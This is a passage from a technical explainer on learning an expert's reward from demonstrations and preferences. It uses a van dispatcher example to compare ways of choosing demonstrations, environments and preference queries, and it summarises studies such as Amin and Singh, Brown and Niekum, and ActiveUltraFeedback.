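Engineers can test the detector by planting a known fault. Bou and colleagues did this with their keywords. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words connected with authority, then checked which of several measures best recovered those words. The repair firm could write a simulated dispatcher who spares tired drivers, hide the drivers' hours from the software, and see whether the simulated log still passes the stopping rule. If it does, a pass on the real log deserves little trust.

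A rule that nobody has thought of can remain after all of this. The firm is more likely to find one if someone who had no part in choosing the features designs the final tests, preferably in conditions the log doesn't cover. The rank test can show in advance which changes in conditions would be informative, though only for the rewards it assumes. Once the software is running, it can refer a decision to a person when the case looks unlike those in the log or the remaining rules give different answers. For the first few months that person could be the dispatcher, if she is willing to take phone calls.

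## Choosing the next demonstration or question

One call with a bridge toll can show whether the expert chooses the nearest or the cheapest option, which a million ordinary records can't do if the two options are always the same. Even when every record carries some information, choosing records well can cut the number needed by a factor of hundreds.

Suppose the firm wants to know how much extra the expert will pay to get a van to a customer ten minutes sooner. The nearer van can cost anything from 1p to £10 more, in whole pence. She always accepts the extra cost up to some limit, say £4.37, and always refuses anything above it.

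| Who picks the toll calls | Calls to find the limit exactly | Calls to find it within 50p |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (they arrive at random) | about 1,500 | about 20 |
| The learner | 10 | 4 |
| A teacher who knows the limit | 2 | 2 |

A learner shown random calls can find the exact limit only once it has seen both £4.37, which she accepts, and £4.38, which she refuses. If one call in a hundred involves a toll, seeing both takes about 150,000 lines of the log. A learner that picks its own calls can ask about £5 first and halve the remaining range with each answer. A teacher can show just the two calls on either side of the limit. Choosing the calls helps much less when an approximate limit is enough.

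### Asking where the policy could lose most

Trinh and colleagues stop collecting demonstrations when a bound on the policy's loss is low enough, and they use a similar bound to choose the next demonstration. For each situation, the learner calculates how much its policy could lose from then on under each sampled reward. It then requests a demonstration in the situation with the highest bound on the loss. The repair firm's learner would skip ordinary calls and request a demonstration on a toll call, where its policy could lose £6.

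In the simulated grid and driving tasks, this rule reduced the share of situations the expert had to demonstrate by about 13 per cent compared with random choice, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement is small, probably because almost any situation in such small tasks reveals something about the reward. The rule should help more with a rare toll call.

The rule selects situations by their possible loss, which isn't quite the same as how much a demonstration would reveal. Much of that loss may come from a decision many steps later, while the expert demonstrates only the next action, which may never have been in doubt. The rule also depends on the learner's prior, so a learner that starts out almost sure of "nearest" has no reason to ask about a toll call.

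### Designing the environment

Cao and colleagues proved that observing an expert in sufficiently different environments can reveal the expert's reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how few environments are needed when the learner can design them.

Suppose a van can wait in any of 100 places, and the firm wants to know how much the dispatcher values each one. Only relative values affect her choices, so the firm can set the worst place at 0 and the best at 1. The method has two stages:

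- To find the best place, the firm pairs up the places and lets her either leave a van where it is or move it to the other place in its pair. Each environment halves the number of candidates, so seven are enough. Another seven find the worst place.
- For each remaining place, she chooses between leaving the van there for good and a gamble that sends it to the worst place with probability α and to the best otherwise. If she is indifferent at α = 0.3, the place is worth 0.7. Six rounds of halving the range for α find every value to within 0.01.

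The total is 20 environments for 100 places and 34 for 10,000. In general it is of order log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error.

These counts depend on strong assumptions. The firm must be able to build any environment, including the gambles, and see what the expert would do in every situation in each one. The expert must also never make a mistake. With 100 places, the 20 environments involve nearly 800 separate choices, so the method reduces the number of environments far more than the number of decisions.

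Amin and Singh also consider a learner restricted to a fixed list of environments. The learner picks the environment that would eliminate the largest share of the remaining rewards in the worst case. This greedy method needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They tested the approach on simulated mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was wrong by more than 5 points on its worst square.

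A firm that can't rebuild its roads might offer bonuses instead. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner add a known reward to each task and watch how the expert's choices change. If every unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, the learner can find them all to within 0.01 using seven such tasks, however many situations there are. This again requires a perfect expert and a suitable environment. Under the flat rate, bonuses for short or cheap trips still could not separate "nearest" from "cheapest", because cost would remain a fixed multiple of distance.

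They also study a learner that has to take tasks as they come. The expert steps in with a demonstration only when the learner's policy falls short by more than ε. For a reward with d unknown weights, their method makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

such mistakes, which is 101 for three weights and ε = 0.1. No method can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε). The bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, but it doesn't promise to identify the reward. If every day brings the same task, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and never find out why it was right.

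Sometimes the learner cannot ask the expert about particular situations but can choose the environment for the next demonstration. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops methods for this case.

### Letting a teacher choose

The dispatcher could pick the examples herself. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that is given the true reward and selects demonstrations to teach it. Each demonstrated action rules out every set of reward weights under which some other action would have been better. At each step, the algorithm adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of weights still possible.

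On two small maps, the algorithm chose starting points where two routes were almost equally good. A route from such a point shows how the expert trades distance against difficult ground, while a route from a point next to the goal shows almost nothing. With random starting points, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on the first map and about eight times as many on the second.

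Brown and Niekum (2018) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that volume can be a misleading measure of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose two vans are equally good for a call, and the dispatcher sends one today and the other on an identical call tomorrow. The learner concludes that their values are exactly equal. The weights that satisfy this equation form a sheet with no volume, so the algorithm calculates that no uncertainty remains and stops, although the weights may still vary widely within the sheet.

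Brown and Niekum treat the choice as a set-cover problem, which avoids the need to compute volumes. They list the facts that determine the expert's policy, then look for the fewest demonstrations that together show all of them. Suppose the software needs to learn how much extra cost, overtime and distance the dispatcher will accept to save ten minutes. For each of the three, it needs one offer that she barely accepts and one that she barely refuses, which makes six facts. The firm has three recorded shifts to choose from.

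| Shift | Cost | Overtime | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | accepts, refuses | accepts | – |
| Tuesday | – | refuses | accepts, refuses |
| Wednesday | accepts, refuses | refuses | accepts |

Monday and Tuesday together show all six facts. A greedy algorithm starts with Wednesday, which shows four, and then needs both Monday and Tuesday. Greedy selection can therefore miss the smallest set, but for set cover its result is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set of demonstrations is NP-hard for one kind of behaviour cloning, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

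A learner can infer even more if it takes into account that a teacher chose the demonstrations. If a good teacher shows the dispatcher accepting a £4.37 surcharge, the dispatcher's limit is probably not much higher, or the teacher would have shown a higher price. Brown and Niekum build a learner that makes this inference and learns faster from well-chosen demonstrations. The same inference would be wrong for an ordinary log, in which £4.37 was just the price that came up.

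People seem to teach better than chance, as the volunteers in Trinh and colleagues' study did, but worse than the algorithms. Cakmak and Lopes recruited people online to teach a robot to cross a map. The demonstrations these people chose unaided were less informative than the best available, but they improved when the instructions explained what makes a demonstration useful. The firm could give the dispatcher the same advice by asking her for calls where she nearly sent a different van.

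### Choosing which pairs to compare

A learner that asks for preference comparisons can also choose its next question. In Zhou and Biyik's method, it chooses the pair whose answer has the highest mutual information with the reward model. This favours pairs for which plausible reward models confidently predict different answers. The learner updates its models after each answer and chooses again. In simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's way of tracking uncertainty predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives did with the same number of questions.

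Standard methods of experimental design choose questions that reduce uncertainty about the scores. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes answers if the aim is to predict which option in each pair people prefer. Suppose the learner knows that reply A scores between 2 and 6 points more than reply B, and that reply C scores between 0.2 points less and 0.4 points more than reply D. The gap between A and B is more uncertain, but the learner already knows that A is better. It should try to find out whether C or D is better.

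Their method therefore divides the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap, and chooses questions to reduce the largest of these ratios. It predicted preferences more accurately than earlier methods with the same number of questions, on both real and synthetic data. But near-ties take many questions to settle, because halving the gap between two replies quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which is better. A firm that only wants good replies loses little by choosing the worse of two that are almost equally good.

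Near-ties may even be a poor choice for training a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected replies to each prompt from 30 open models and compared several rules for choosing which two to judge. It then used each rule's preferences to train a policy directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy score averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model score comes from one.

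| Which two replies to judge | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two that are both likely to be good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One from a large model and one from a small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. Pairs with a wide gap in quality worked well, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a clearer training signal, since a choice between two strong replies gives little information about what to avoid.

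Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two wide-gap rules in the fourth and fifth rows outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match reward models trained on the full dataset without active selection. A firm can't assume that a reduction measured on one kind of training will carry over to another.

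The last row of the table needed no judgements because the researchers always labelled the large model's reply as the better one. This labelling gave the best policy under one training method but did much worse under two others, and it was the worst choice for the reward model. A language model judged the replies for the other rows, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules would save with human judges. Generating 30 replies per prompt also adds computing costs, so the method is worthwhile only when judgements are the main expense.

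### Asking in words

A language model can also ask people what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. It posed test cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions. The study had 388 participants, some of whom used other methods for comparison. They gave their views on which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept.

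In six of ten comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user. Yes-or-no questions did better in every area, though the difference for moral judgements was not statistically significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and stronger models may well ask better questions.

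Concrete cases can also correct how people describe their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". If the dispatcher says she always sends the cheapest van, the firm should still show her a few toll calls.

Unlike the other methods, an open question can add a rule to the list. If the dispatcher only chooses between vans described by distance and cost, her choices can't reveal that she spares tired drivers. She may say so if the firm asks why she passed over the nearest van.

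### When choosing helps little or misleads

The ten-question search for the dispatcher's limit works only if she answers every question correctly. If she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 60 per cent, and one early mistake discards the half of the range that contains her limit. A learner that lowers the weight of unlikely limits, instead of eliminating them, can recover from a mistake but needs more answers.

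The most useful questions are the ones she answers least consistently. Suppose she is a softmax expert who accepts a price £1 above her limit 27 per cent of the time. Even if the firm always asks about prices at her limit, the standard error of its estimate after n answers is about £2/√n. It takes 16 answers to reduce the error to 50p and 40,000 to reduce it to a penny. Good choices still save the firm from going through calls without a toll, but they no longer halve the error with each answer.

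Choosing questions carefully can introduce errors if the learner's model of the expert is wrong. Suppose the expert refuses a £3 surcharge because the nearer van's driver is tired, but the learner has no record of drivers' hours. It infers that her limit is below £3 and uses its remaining questions on prices in the wrong range. Random calls would at least keep producing cases that contradict this inference.

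Chosen examples also misrepresent ordinary work. If half the training records are toll calls, fitting a policy class that can't represent her rule exactly will favour accuracy on toll calls over accuracy on the other 99 per cent of her work. The error rate on the chosen records won't show this, so the firm should keep a random sample of ordinary calls for testing.

Some informative questions can't be asked. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots, whose users can judge a setting only after trying it. The comparison that would reveal most about a user's aims may require a physical outcome that no setting produces, or one that the robot can't yet produce reliably. The paper's method learns what each setting does to the user and what the user wants at the same time. In simulations, it needed fewer trials than choosing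 by mutual information alone.

The repair firm can invent any call it likes, but the dispatcher's answers to unrealistic calls may be unreliable. A £500 toll might separate two rules perfectly, but she has never faced one, and her answer may not predict what she would do about a £6 toll.
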